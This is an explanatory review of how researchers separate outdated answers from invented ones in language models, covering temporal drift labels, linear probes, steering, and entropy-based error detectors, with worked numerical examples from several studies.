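# Telling outdated answers from invented ones in language models, and whether temporal drift has its own internal direction

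## What separates an outdated answer from an invented one

A large language model learns to predict the next word from a very large body of text, and most of what it can state about the world comes from that text. The text ends at some date, but governments, owners and football coaches keep changing. In *RAG or Learning?*, Liu, Cao and Li use the term knowledge drift for the way a model's predictions go out of date because training ties it to a fixed snapshot of the world. A wrong answer may therefore repeat something that used to be true, or it may state something that was never true. The two errors look the same to a reader, so researchers have tried to separate them by examining the answers and by examining the numbers a model computes while producing them.

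The correct answer to the question of who governs Pennsylvania in 2024 is Josh Shapiro, who took office in January 2023. A model whose training text ended in September 2022 could wrongly name Tom Wolf, who was governor at that time; Tom Corbett, whom Wolf replaced in 2015; or Pat Toomey, who represented the state in the US Senate but was never its governor. *The Geometry of Forgetting* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama-2-7B-Chat, Meta's 7-billion-parameter chat model, answered Wolf. The Corbett and Toomey answers are made up here for comparison.

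Naming Wolf or Corbett is stale recall, because each was once the correct answer to the question and has since been replaced. Naming Toomey is confabulation, because he was never the correct answer. An invented answer can name a real person and invent only that person's link to the job. When asked who coaches the Croatian club NK Lokomotiva in 2026, the same model named Bilić, a real and well-known coach, but the correct answer was Jelavić.

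### Facts with dates attached

"The governor of Pennsylvania is Tom Wolf" was once true and is now false, so the governorship is easier to work with as a function of time. Elbadry and colleagues represent a fact as an entity (Pennsylvania), a relation (head of government), and a list of holders with their start and end dates. Given a date, the function returns the person who held the post then.

| Holder | Start | End | For a model with a cutoff of September 2022 |
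|---|---|---|---|
| Tom Corbett | January 2011 | January 2015 | earlier holder |
| Tom Wolf | January 2015 | January 2023 | holder at cutoff |
| Josh Shapiro | January 2023 | in office | took office after the cutoff |

The training cutoff, written τ, is the latest date that a model's training data substantially covers. Write a(φ, t) for the correct answer to fact φ at time t. The fact has drifted, for a given model, when

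a(φ, τ) ≠ a(φ, now).

Elbadry and colleagues define "now" as 27 April 2026, the date of their frozen copy of Wikidata, a public database of structured facts. The answer to who governs Pennsylvania has drifted for Llama-2, because Wolf was governor at the model's training cutoff and Shapiro is governor "now". It has not drifted for a model with a cutoff of June 2024, when Shapiro was already in office.

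The formula compares only two dates and leaves out everything between them. Donald Trump was US president in mid-2020 and again in April 2026, so by this measure the presidency has not drifted for a model with a mid-2020 cutoff, even though Joe Biden held the office for four years and the model has no record of it. Elbadry and colleagues avoid this problem in their rule for individual questions, which depends on whether the correct holder for the year asked about took office after the cutoff.

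There is some weak evidence that models store facts with dates attached. Herel, Bartek and colleagues (2024), in *Time Awareness in Large Language Models*, plotted the probability that Llama 3.2 3B, another small Meta model, gives to sentences naming Biden or Trump as president in different years. The preferred name shifted in line with their terms. Herel and colleagues interpret the predictions for years after the end of 2023, where the training data stops, as extrapolation. The result covers only one office in one model, but it fits a stored timeline better than a single stored name.

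*LLMLagBench* (2025), a benchmark for finding where a model's training data actually ends, found that models often have several partial cutoffs, corresponding to different phases of training. It also cites work by Cheng and colleagues, who traced part of the mismatch between stated and actual cutoffs to outdated pages in web crawls and to duplicates missed during cleaning. If an office changed hands between two partial cutoffs, whether the fact counts as having drifted depends on which cutoff one picks.

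### Drift belongs to the fact, staleness to the answer

Drift is a property of a fact and a model together, whereas stale recall and confabulation are properties of an answer. The governorship of Pennsylvania has drifted for Llama-2 whether the model answers Wolf, Corbett or Toomey, and a calendar and a list of governors are enough to show it.

Language models give both outdated and invented answers about drifted facts. In the first version of their study, Elbadry and colleagues count 355 answers from Llama-2 that named a past holder of a drifted fact, 165 of them the holder at cutoff and 190 an earlier one. Llama-2 confabulated on drifted facts 864 times, more than twice as often. For Google's Gemma-2-9B, the counts were 127 outdated answers and 135 confabulations. (The study uses "stale recall" only for earlier holders and labels the holder at cutoff separately; the 355 and the 127 combine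 both labels.) So even a perfect detector of drift would not show whether an answer was outdated or invented.

An answer can also be outdated without any drift. Asked who owned the laptop maker Dynabook in 2020, Llama-2 answered Toshiba. Sharp owned it by then, well before the model's cutoff, and still does, so the fact has not changed since training. This kind of error is an anachronism. A newer training run would not necessarily fix it, because the model could have learned the right answer the first time.

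### What a wrong answer is still good for

Someone who learns that "Wolf" is outdated can infer that the model has accurate information about the governorship up to a certain date, and that a current source will supply the rest. "Toomey" doesn't support that inference, because if the model can name a senator as governor for 2024, there is no particular reason to trust its answer for 2018.

Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, build a benchmark on much the same distinction. They judge hallucination against the model's training data and the user's input, and factuality against the world. In their example, a model with a cutoff of September 2023 is asked about the latest Summer Olympics after the 2024 Paris games and answers Tokyo. The answer is false but agrees with the training data, so they do not count it as a hallucination. They do count a glowing description of a Hong Kong bookshop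 that does not exist. A model can avoid inventing a bookshop by declining to answer when unsure, but to correct its Olympics answer it needs new information, for instance from a search system that retrieves current documents. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) adopts the same split. It also notes that HalluLens uses Wikipedia as a stand-in for training data that outsiders cannot inspect, and that the stand-in is imperfect for long answers.

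The Olympics example is a clearer case than the Pennsylvania one of an outdated answer that is consistent with the training data. "The latest" names no year, so a model can answer faithfully from its data and still be out of date. The Pennsylvania question asks about 2024, which data from 2022 cannot cover, so answering "Wolf" is a projection. It is a poor projection because Pennsylvania bars a governor from a third consecutive term, and text from before September 2022 already made clear that Wolf would leave office in January 2023. It is therefore hard to call the answer consistent with the training data, although the model did retrieve a true past governor.

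A second complication is that a wrong answer can draw on what a model has learned about a subject and still never have been true. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) separates wrong answers that draw on such learned associations from wrong answers that don't. Toomey could easily belong to the first group, since a great deal of text connects him with Pennsylvania. But these associations aren't enough to make an answer outdated, because an outdated answer must once have been correct.

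An outdated treatment recommendation can still hurt a patient as badly as an invented one. In *Facts Fade Fast*, Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025) study medical recommendations that newer research has superseded, and warn that a model that has memorised the old ones can give harmful advice. The distinction between outdated and invented answers matters for how to fix the error.

### Two uses of "confabulation"

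Other papers use "confabulation" in a narrower sense. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) reserves it for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed, the number that fixes a model's random choices when it writes. For example, a model asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes names the right variant of a protein and sometimes a wrong one, even with identical instructions. The paper distinguishes these answers from errors that a model repeats consistently because it learned them from bad data. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* uses the word similarly, for answers that a model gives without sufficient knowledge and that may contradict one another from sample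 to sample.

Elbadry and colleagues instead take a single answer per question, generated by always choosing the most probable next token, and call it a confabulation if the fact has drifted and the answer matches no recorded holder. They don't consider whether the answer would change on a second try. If a model named Toomey ten times out of ten, it would be confabulating by their definition but not by that of Farquhar and colleagues. If it wavered between Wolf and Corbett, only Farquhar and colleagues would call that confabulation. Semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning of an answer varies over repeated samples, is designed to detect the narrower kind that Farquhar and colleagues define, and how well it detects the broader kind is a separate question.

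### Reading and altering activations

Most current language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and pass them through a stack of layers. At each token position, the model keeps a vector, or list of numbers, called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. Llama-2-7B-Chat has 32 layers, and its residual stream has 4,096 numbers at each position.

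A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on these vectors. It multiplies each number in a vector by a weight, sums the products, adds a constant and converts the total into a probability. *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (2026) explains that researchers use probes to test what information a network encodes linearly, meaning in a form that a weighted sum can pick out.

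Suppose the residual stream had only two numbers, x and y, and a drift probe had learned the score 2x − y − 0.5. A question about Pennsylvania whose answer has drifted produces the activation (1.5, 0.5). Its score is 3 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 2, which the logistic function converts to a 0.88 probability of drift. A question about an unchanged fact produces (0.3, 1.1). Its score is 0.6 − 1.1 − 0.5 = −1, a probability of 0.27.

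The weights (2, −1) also describe the direction in the plane along which the drift score rises fastest. A second probe, for correctness, has the weights (1, 2). It gives 1.5 + 1 = 2.5 for the Pennsylvania question and 0.3 + 2.2 = 2.5 for the unchanged fact, so it doesn't distinguish them. The two directions are at right angles, and a method that measures only one misses whatever varies only along the other. This is the idea behind the claim that drift has its own direction. But where the activations lie matters as much as the angle between the probes. If the unchanged fact were at (0, 0), it would score lower than the Pennsylvania question on both probes, with −0.5 rather than 2 for drift and 0 rather than 2.5 for correctness.

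Researchers often grade a detector by its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. For example, if two drifted facts score 2 and 0.4 and two unchanged facts score −1 and 0.9, the drifted fact scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

Subtracting the average activation of one class from that of another also gives a direction, without any training. With one example in each class, the difference of means in the toy case is (1.5, 0.5) − (0.3, 1.1) = (1.2, −0.6). Steering means adding such a direction to a model's activations, or removing it, and then running the remaining layers. Adding (1.2, −0.6) to the activation of the unchanged fact turns it into that of the drifted one. Removing the direction from both leaves each at (0.5, 1), and the probe can no longer distinguish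 them. Steering tests whether the model's answer depends on the information, which is much harder to establish than its presence, which a probe can show.

### The main study and its two versions

Much of the direct evidence on drift comes from a May 2026 paper by Elbadry and colleagues at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence and the Bulgarian institute INSAIT. They asked six models 3,511 questions about 1,342 facts. The models have 2 to 9 billion parameters and training cutoffs between September 2022 and June 2024. The questions concern heads of government, head coaches, chairs of organisations and owners in years from 2010 to 2026.

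The paper has two versions that make different claims. The first, *The Geometry of Forgetting*, reports that a linear probe trained on drift labels reaches an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.95 across the six models, on a controlled split restricted to query years after each model's cutoff. Methods based on uncertainty or correctness average between 0.49 and 0.57. The first version concludes from these results, and from tests of the angles between probes, that any method based on correctness or uncertainty cannot detect drift "by construction". The abstract of the revised version, retitled *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, reports an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.93 for the drift probe and limits the claim to the models tested.

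The lower figures change little, but the narrower claim is an improvement. "By construction" would cover every such method in every model, while the first version's limitations section leaves open whether the result holds for the largest models. In that version's comparison table, a probe trained to predict semantic entropy also scores 0.75 ± 0.12 on Gemma-2-2B, the smallest of the six models. That is well short of a good detector, but a method that was blind by construction should have scored about 0.5.

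## Labelling a model's wrong answers as outdated or invented

Published classifications of model errors can put outdated and invented answers in the same category. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates its category of outdated and anachronistic errors with the claim that Haruki Murakami won the Nobel Prize in Literature in 2016. Murakami has never won it, so the claim is invented, even though it contains a date. To sort such cases reliably, researchers need a dated list of everyone who has held a post and a fixed rule for comparing a model's answer with that list.

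### Dated timelines and dated questions

Elbadry and colleagues first chose four relations that each have one clear holder at a time, and whose holder changes over the years. They took every date from one frozen copy of Wikidata, so the same answer key applies to all six models.

Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, collected 8,746 changes of holder from the same database and set conditions for using a timeline. One term must end where the next begins, which rules out vacancies. The outgoing holder must have served for a minimum time, since training text may barely mention someone who lasted a few weeks. Only one person may hold the post at once, and every holder needs a standard English name in the database. A program checked the records against these conditions, and the paper calls those that passed "verified". The researchers don't claim to have checked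 any by hand, but they released a sample of 200 for others to audit.

The labels depend on each model's training cutoff, which Elbadry and colleagues set as a single date. Their 3,511 questions average two or three query years per fact. Each model answers every question once, in at most 25 tokens, for a total of 21,066 answers.

*DyKnow* (Mousavi, Alghisi and Riccardi, 2024) uses present-tense questions with no year, such as which club Cristiano Ronaldo plays for, and sorts the answers into correct, outdated and irrelevant. Undated questions show whether a model is up to date. Questions with a year also show whether it can put the holders of a position in the right order, so they allow another kind of mistake, such as naming a recent governor for a year before he took office.

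### From an answer to a label

Suppose a question asks who coaches the football club Paris Saint-Germain (PSG) in 2024, and Llama-2 answers "Coach Tuchel." The labelling program first discards unusable outputs, such as strings made up mostly of symbols. It then puts the answer in lower case and strips the punctuation, which leaves "coach tuchel". It compares this with the names on PSG's timeline in five steps and stops at the first match:

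1. The whole answer equals a holder's name. "Coach tuchel" is not "thomas tuchel", so this fails.
2. The significant words match, once the program has dropped articles, titles and role nouns such as "coach". That leaves "tuchel".
3. The last name matches.
4. A single word of the answer matches part of a name.
5. A single geographic word matches.

If step 2 also requires the first name, the match comes at step 3. Either way, the program matches the answer to Thomas Tuchel. If the answer had fitted two holders equally well, the program would have recorded no match.

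The program then uses dates to choose the label. Luis Enrique, PSG's coach in 2024, took over in July 2023, after Llama-2's cutoff, so the program marks the question as drifted. The model's answer, Tuchel, left in December 2020, well before the cutoff, so the program labels the answer STALE-RECALL. The program looks for refusal phrases only when no name matches, so "I'm not certain, but I think it is Tuchel" would get the same label.

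The dataset has five main labels:

| Label | Did the correct holder take office after the cutoff? | Whom the model names | Example for Llama-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| STABLE-CORRECT | No | The correct holder | Andrew Bailey, head of the Bank of England since March 2020 |
| ANACHRONISM | No | Someone whose term ended before the cutoff | Toshiba as owner of Dynabook in 2020 |
| STALE-RECALL | Yes | Someone whose term ended before the cutoff | Tuchel as coach of PSG |
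| OBSOLETE-CURRENT | Yes | The holder at cutoff, since replaced | Tom Wolf as governor of Pennsylvania in 2024 |
| CONFABULATION | Yes | Nobody on the timeline | Bilić as coach of NK Lokomotiva in 2026 |

ANACHRONISM and STALE-RECALL both describe a model naming a past holder of a post. If Llama-2 names Tuchel for 2021, when Mauricio Pochettino had the job, the answer is an anachronism, while the same answer for 2024 is stale recall. The labels differ only in whether the correct holder took office after the cutoff, so comparing them is a useful test of whether a probe responds to drift or just to the naming of a past holder.

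### Who counts as stale

The appendix applies the label STALE-RECALL more narrowly than the main text does. Its rule excludes Wolf, because his term had not ended by the cutoff. The main text uses the label for outdated answers that a model retrieves with confidence.

This matters for any claim about "stale recall" in the paper. A model that learned the governorship correctly and then stopped learning would be expected to answer Wolf. Tuchel is a stranger answer, because both Pochettino and Christophe Galtier had succeeded him at PSG by September 2022, early enough for the training text to include them. A model that still names Tuchel for 2024 has missed one change after its cutoff and also failed to use two from before it. New training data would supply Luis Enrique's name, but the model might still answer with a better-known predecessor.

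The paper's entropy figures for stale recall and its main steering direction are both based on answers like Tuchel. A finding that models are fairly confident in such answers may well hold for answers like Wolf, but that needs to be measured separately. Across the six models, the narrow label leaves out 396 of the 850 outdated answers on drifted questions because they name the holder at cutoff.

The paper's main text defines drift for facts, while its appendix defines it for individual questions. The two definitions give different results for a question about who was governor of Pennsylvania in 2018. Pennsylvania's governor is a drifted fact for Llama-2, but the 2018 question has not drifted, because its correct answer is Tom Wolf, who took office in 2015. If Llama-2 answers Tom Corbett, the error is an anachronism under the appendix's definition but stale recall under the main text's.

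The question-level rule is the more sensible way to label answers, because nothing that happened in 2023 can make an answer about 2018 outdated. However, it makes the drift label depend partly on the year in the question, since later years are more likely to have new holders. A probe could therefore learn to detect the year instead of drift.

### What the labels add up to

Elbadry and colleagues report these counts in the first version of their study:

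| Model (cutoff) | Stable-correct | Anachronism | Earlier holder (STALE-RECALL) | Holder at cutoff (OBSOLETE-CURRENT) | Confabulation | Wrong on an undrifted question | Other or excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B (Sep 2022) | 279 | 130 | 190 | 165 | 864 | 1,611 | 272 |
| Mistral-7B (Sep 2023) | 422 | 279 | 58 | 46 | 395 | 1,927 | 384 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (Dec 2023) | 538 | 335 | 76 | 81 | 332 | 2,059 | 90 |
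| Qwen-2.5-7B (Jun 2024) | 261 | 252 | 18 | 19 | 226 | 2,682 | 53 |
| Gemma-2-9B (Jun 2024) | 763 | 545 | 71 | 56 | 135 | 1,907 | 34 |
| Gemma-2-2B (Jun 2024) | 352 | 362 | 41 | 29 | 187 | 2,287 | 253 |

Llama-2 gave 190 earlier-holder answers and Qwen-2.5 gave 18, but Qwen-2.5 had fewer chances to give them because fewer posts changed hands after its later cutoff. The counts therefore don't show that Qwen-2.5 is ten times less prone to such answers. Gemma-2-9B, which has the same cutoff as Qwen-2.5, gave 71. Eighteen examples are too few to say much about stale recall in Qwen-2.5.

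Wrong answers on undrifted questions are by far the largest group, making up 59% of all answers and 76% of Qwen-2.5's. The group is labelled STABLE-CONFAB, but not every answer in it is invented. For example, if Llama-2 names Wolf as governor for 2013, when Corbett held the office, the answer falls in this group because the question has not drifted and Wolf was in office at the cutoff. Elbadry and colleagues use the group only to balance the classes when they train probes, and do not analyse it separately. Its size shows that these models have learned very little about most of the facts in the dataset. Stable-correct answers make up only 7% of the total for Qwen-2.5 and 22% for Gemma-2-9B, the best of the six models.

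Mousavi and colleagues asked the same Llama-2 chat model about 130 facts on better-known subjects, namely large economies, star athletes and major organisations. 51% of its answers were correct, 37% were outdated and 12% were irrelevant. Outdated answers therefore outnumbered irrelevant ones, the reverse of the pattern on drifted questions in the Elbadry dataset.

Part of the gap comes from the scoring. Mousavi and colleagues ask each question in three wordings and count the fact as correct if any of the three answers is correct. If none is correct but at least one is outdated, they count the fact as outdated. A fact counts as irrelevant only if all three answers are irrelevant, which lowers that figure. They also count anachronisms as outdated. Fame probably explains much of the rest, since a model trained on thousands of mentions of a country's leaders can usually name someone who did hold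 the office. Language models therefore have no general rate of giving outdated rather than invented answers, because the rate depends on whom the question is about.

### Where the cutoff really falls

Every label except "correct" depends on the model's cutoff, which can be defined in several ways. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026), a benchmark of financial knowledge, distinguishes four dates: the one the developer states, the one the model gives when asked, the one implied by which facts the model claims to know, and the one at which its accuracy drops. To date the drop in accuracy, the benchmark sets a threshold halfway between chance and the model's accuracy on 2015–2020, then finds the last quarter in which the two-quarter average accuracy stays above it. If a model scored 85% on 2015–2020 and guessing would give 25%, the threshold would be 55%.

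*LLMLagBench* also looks for a drop, using 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025 that nobody could have answered in advance. Another model scores each answer from 0 to 2, and an algorithm searches the time-ordered scores for sudden changes in the average. The resulting cutoff dates can be far from the official ones. For gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI states July 2024, the model's own answer is September 2021, and the benchmark's estimate is September 2023.

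Llama-3.1-8B, one of the six models in the Elbadry study, has several such estimates. Meta gives December 2023, and *LLMLagBench* finds March 2023 for the chat version. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) gave the base version, from before chat training, openings such as "In 2021 there" and found the point at which a present or future verb becomes more likely than a past one. With months added to the prompt, this gave April 2023. An older method, which checks how well a model predicts dated versions of Wikipedia pages, gave May 2019.

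These results do not prove that Meta's date is wrong. Across 13 models, the monthly verb test misses the stated cutoff by nine months on average, so a miss of eight months is ordinary. The Wikipedia method misses by 2.7 years. The drop in *LLMLagBench* is also weaker evidence for the small model, which averaged only 0.56 out of 2 before it. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 shows two drops, in February and September 2023. The larger model probably retained more from the last months of data, when little had yet been written about recent events.

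For labelling, though, what a model learned matters more than what its developer trained it on. Suppose Llama-3.1 names Galtier as PSG's coach for 2024. Luis Enrique replaced him in July 2023, before the stated cutoff, so the answer counts as an anachronism. With a cutoff of March 2023, it would count as ordinary drift, because Galtier was still coach then. If drift were often mislabelled as anachronism in this way, anachronisms would cluster around posts that changed hands in the last months before the stated cutoff. Relabelling the answers with both dates would show how many labels depend on the choice of cutoff.

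Leaving a gap around the cutoff would remove many borderline changes of coach or governor. *ScienceMeter* (2025), which tests knowledge of scientific papers, leaves three months on each side because papers can appear online before their official publication date. For a cutoff of December 2023, old knowledge ends in September 2023 and new knowledge begins in March 2024. A gap of this size would not cover the nine months between the two dates for Llama-3.1. The controlled split in the Elbadry study doesn't solve the problem either, because it restricts the year in the question and not the date on which a new person took the post.

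A single cutoff date may not fit a whole model. *FinCutBench* (2026) reviews evidence that effective cutoffs differ between sources of text, and that financial knowledge varies with the company and the type of fact. A model could know about a new coach at PSG but have missed an older change at a small Croatian club. In that case, anachronisms would be more common for obscure subjects than for famous ones, even when the changes happened at the same time.

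### Errors in the matching and in the answer key

Elbadry and colleagues check their labelling program with 73 regression tests. These can catch code that departs from its rules, but they can't show that the rules assign the right label to a real answer.

A true name can be mislabelled as a confabulation if the timeline lists the person only under an alias. The former Brazil coach Tite was born Adenor Leonardo Bacchi, and if the timeline contains only "Tite", none of the five steps will match his full name. A surname alone can also fail to match. If the timeline includes both Pierre and Justin Trudeau, "Trudeau" is ambiguous and counts as no match, even though both men were prime ministers of Canada. Reading a sample of the answers labelled as confabulations would reveal these errors, as would searching Wikidata's lists of alternative names.

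Lenient matching causes the opposite mistake. If a model invented a governor of Pennsylvania named "Michael Wolf", the last-name step would match him to Tom Wolf and label the answer outdated. Finding these cases requires reading the matched answers and looking for first names that don't fit.

Missing holders are harder to spot. Football clubs often appoint caretakers for a few weeks, and if Wikidata omits one, a model's correct answer naming him is labelled a confabulation. These labelling errors would be concentrated in the gaps between recorded terms, and would affect coaches more than heads of government. The checks that Hossain and colleagues apply would exclude timelines with visible gaps, but the remaining dataset would have unusually tidy histories.

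Years when a post changed hands cause a related problem. Galtier coached PSG for the first half of 2023 and Luis Enrique for the second. If the answer key lists Luis Enrique as the main holder for 2023, Llama-2's answer "Galtier" counts as outdated, although it was true for half the year. Questions that name a month would avoid most of these wrong labels.

When a model attaches a real person to the wrong role, as with Bilić at NK Lokomotiva, the label CONFABULATION is correct but doesn't capture a possible cause. Bilić coached Lokomotiv Moscow in 2012 and 2013, and the model may have confused the two clubs. Looking up unmatched names elsewhere in Wikidata would help separate such mix-ups from names with no apparent connection to the role, since the two kinds of error may well have different causes.

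Wikidata itself contains mistakes. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) audited its own questions about obscure subjects and found that around 75% of those on company headquarters had outdated answers. For example, Wikidata still placed the streaming company Roku in Los Gatos years after its 2019 move to San Jose. Other fields didn't mean what the question assumed. The "creator" of one Giacometti sculpture, for instance, was the foundry that cast the bronze. Heads of government and coaches of large clubs surely get more attention from editors than headquarters do, but owners and chairs of minor organisations may not.

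An outdated answer key is especially damaging here because it reverses the labels. If the key still listed Galtier as PSG's coach, a model that answered Luis Enrique would be marked wrong and one that answered Galtier would be marked right. *When Benchmarks Age* (Jiang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) examined five popular benchmarks that were never updated, selecting the questions whose answers can change and searching the web for current answers in July 2025. Between 24% and 64% of the benchmark answers to these questions were outdated. Models gave a current answer that the benchmark marked wrong on 8% to 24% of the questions, depending on the model and the benchmark. In a hand-checked sample of 105 answers from the search, about one in ten was inaccurate. Such errors could account for a fair part of the 24% outdated rate but not much of the 64% rate.

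Dated timelines prevent most errors from outdated answer keys, since the governor of Pennsylvania in 2018 will not change. Recent entries can still be out of date, because an editor may not have recorded a new holder by the day of the snapshot. Jiang and colleagues suggest that outdated keys penalize newer models more, because those models more often give the current answer. In the Elbadry dataset, a sign of this problem would be several models with late cutoffs giving the same name and all being labelled wrong.

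## What confidence and consistency checks can tell apart

People who ask a model who the governor is usually don't have a dated list of governors to check the answer against, so everyday error checks rely on the model's output. Some use the probabilities the model assigns to possible next tokens. Others are based on whether the model's answers agree when the same question is repeated.

### Entropy over tokens and over meanings

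Before writing each token, a model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Token entropy measures how widely those probabilities spread:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability of token i, and low entropy counts as high confidence. Suppose Llama-2 is about to name Pennsylvania's governor in 2024 and gives "Wolf" a probability of 0.7, "Corbett" 0.2 and "Toomey" 0.1. The entropy is 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80. If "Wolf" had 0.98 and the other two had 0.01 each, the entropy would be 0.11. Ten names with 0.1 each would give 2.30.

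Token entropy also rises when there are several ways to phrase one answer. "Tom Wolf", "Governor Wolf" and "It was Tom Wolf" begin with different tokens, so the entropy of the first token can be high even if every likely answer names the same man. Farquhar and colleagues avoid this with semantic entropy, which compares whole answers. They sample ten answers to a question, group two together if each implies the other, and compute the entropy over the groups. In the simplest version, a group's probability is its share of the answers. The semantic entropy is then 0 if all ten answers name Wolf, in whatever words, and 1.28 if four name one politician, three name another, two name a third and one names a fourth.

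Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy, which groups answers by meaning, predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for an entropy that treats each wording as a separate answer. But the grouping can fail. When a model gave the launch date of a British television service sometimes as "1998" and sometimes as "1 October 1998", the method treated these as two answers and wrongly flagged a correct answer.

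### Errors that repeat

If Llama-2 answers "Tom Wolf" ten times out of ten, with a probability of 0.98 each time, its token entropy is about 0.1 and its semantic entropy is 0. A well-learned correct answer would score the same, so the outdated answer passes both checks. When the University of Oxford (2024) announced the semantic entropy method, Farquhar said, "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that."

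In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how much worse detectors perform on such mistakes. They asked four models trivia and science questions, sampled 15 answers to each question that a model got wrong, and called an error self-consistent if all 15 meant the same as the model's most probable answer. They tested each detector separately on the self-consistent errors and on the other errors. The table gives the range of AUROCs across the four models and two sets of questions.

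| Detector | Errors that vary | Errors repeated in all 15 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Small neural network trained on activations | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |

Semantic entropy's score collapses almost by definition, because it measures how much answers vary between samples, and Tan and colleagues selected errors that don't vary. The score can even fall below 0.5, because some correct answers do vary. The detector that reads activations also scores 0.06 to 0.14 lower on repeated errors, so these are somewhat harder to tell from correct answers inside the network too. Between 1 and 72 billion parameters, larger models made fewer of the varying errors but about as many of the repeated ones.

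Adding a detector that uses a second model's activations raised the scores on repeated errors to between 0.81 and 0.93. This works because models rarely share these errors. A larger Llama model repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where one Qwen model had repeated an error. Outdated answers would probably overlap much more, since two models trained on text from 2022 will both have learned that Wolf was governor. A second model is mainly useful for detecting outdated answers if its training data are more recent.

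Because trivia and science questions mostly have fixed answers, most of the repeated errors in this experiment were probably never true. A model can invent an answer and give it every time, so repetition alone doesn't show that an answer is outdated.

### How confident the models are in stale answers

In the first version of their study, Elbadry and colleagues report average entropies for three of their labels: 1.12 for STABLE-CORRECT, 1.99 for STALE-RECALL and 2.93 for CONFABULATION. If these figures use natural logarithms, as the formula above does, they correspond to probability spread evenly over about 3, 7 and 19 tokens. The STALE-RECALL average covers only answers that name an earlier holder, such as Tuchel, and not answers like "Wolf".

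The first version describes the models as confident in stale answers because they retrieve something they learned. Its appendix calls these answers perfectly self-consistent across samples, but doesn't report their semantic entropy separately. The averages don't fit that description well. Stale answers lie almost exactly halfway between correct answers and confabulations, and a model with an entropy of 1.99 would usually vary its answers when sampled, unless most of the spread comes from different wordings of the same answer.

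Entropy is a weak detector of stale answers, but it does better than chance. When a filter flags the 20% of answers with the highest entropy, 55% of stale answers pass, compared with the 80% that would pass if entropy carried no information about staleness. Similarly, 31% of stale answers are more confident than the median correct answer, compared with the 50% expected from an uninformative check.

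The share that passes varies from 37% for Llama-3.1 to 72% for Qwen-2.5, although the Qwen figure is based on at most 18 answers. According to the appendix, more stale answers pass at lower percentiles. That is backwards if the check flags everything above the threshold, because lowering the threshold can only flag more answers.

### Detecting drift and sorting the errors

The results that Elbadry and colleagues stress most concern a different task, which is to detect whether the correct answer has changed since the model's cutoff. They tested eight measures based on outputs, including token entropy, semantic entropy and the length of the answer. They also tested three methods that read activations:

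- A semantic entropy probe predicts from a single pass through the model whether its sampled answers would vary in meaning.
- SAPLMA is a small neural network that learns from labelled examples to tell true statements from false ones.
- CCS, or contrast-consistent search, needs no labels and looks for a direction along which a statement and its negation get opposite truth values.

These eleven methods average between 0.49 and 0.57 on the controlled split, compared with 0.89 for a probe trained on drift labels. The semantic entropy probe has the highest average of the eleven, largely because of its score on Gemma-2-2B. Elbadry and colleagues attribute CCS's average of 0.54 to a conflict inside the model between the old answer and partial evidence of the new one. But that average has a margin of error of 0.03, so there is little effect to explain, and a model can have seen at most indirect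 evidence of someone who took office after its cutoff.

The low scores look like a failure of these methods, but even a flawless error detector would get a low score on this task. Imagine one that gives every wrong answer a 1 and every correct answer a 0. Llama-2 gave 2,020 labelled answers to questions that had not drifted, and 86% of them were wrong. Its answers to drifted questions were nearly all wrong too, since the correct holder took office after its cutoff. If one picks a random answer of each kind, the two therefore tie 86% of the time, and the drifted one scores higher 14% of the time. Counting ties as half, the AUROC is

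0.14 + 0.86 / 2 = 0.57.

The same calculation gives 0.54 for Qwen-2.5 and 0.62 for Gemma-2-9B, with an average of 0.58 over the six models. These counts cover all query years, and the mix on the controlled split may differ. Even so, methods built to find errors could find them well and still score close to chance here, because the models made so many errors about facts that had not changed. The near-chance scores alone are therefore poor evidence that the network represents drift separately.

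The drift label is the same for stale recall and confabulation, but confidence might help tell them apart. Their average entropies differ by 0.94, slightly more than those of stale and correct answers. The first version nevertheless describes the failure of confidence-based methods as if it covered both tasks, and gives no output baseline for telling stale recall from confabulation.

Averages alone don't show how well entropy would separate the two groups. If entropy followed a bell curve in both groups, with a standard deviation of 1, a gap of 0.94 between the averages would mean an AUROC of about 0.75. With a standard deviation of 2, the AUROC would be about 0.63.

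The missing comparison would be easy to run on the existing data. It would use only the drifted questions that a model answered wrongly. For each model, an AUROC would show how well token entropy, semantic entropy and each of the three activation methods separate stale answers from confabulations. Llama-2 gave plenty of both kinds of answer, but Qwen-2.5 gave too few stale answers to support a firm conclusion. The test would be worth running both with and without answers like "Wolf".

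The comparison should also stay within one type of post. Models are probably more confident about heads of government than about the chairs of small organisations, and more likely to name someone who really held the office. If the comparison mixed the two, entropy could appear to separate stale answers from invented ones when it mostly reflected how well known the post was.

Even if entropy separated outdated answers from invented ones well, it would have limited use by itself, because a user doesn't know in advance which answers are wrong. High entropy would suggest that an answer is probably invented, but low entropy would suggest only that it is either correct or outdated. To tell which, the user would still need to know whether the fact had changed.

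### Naming a date

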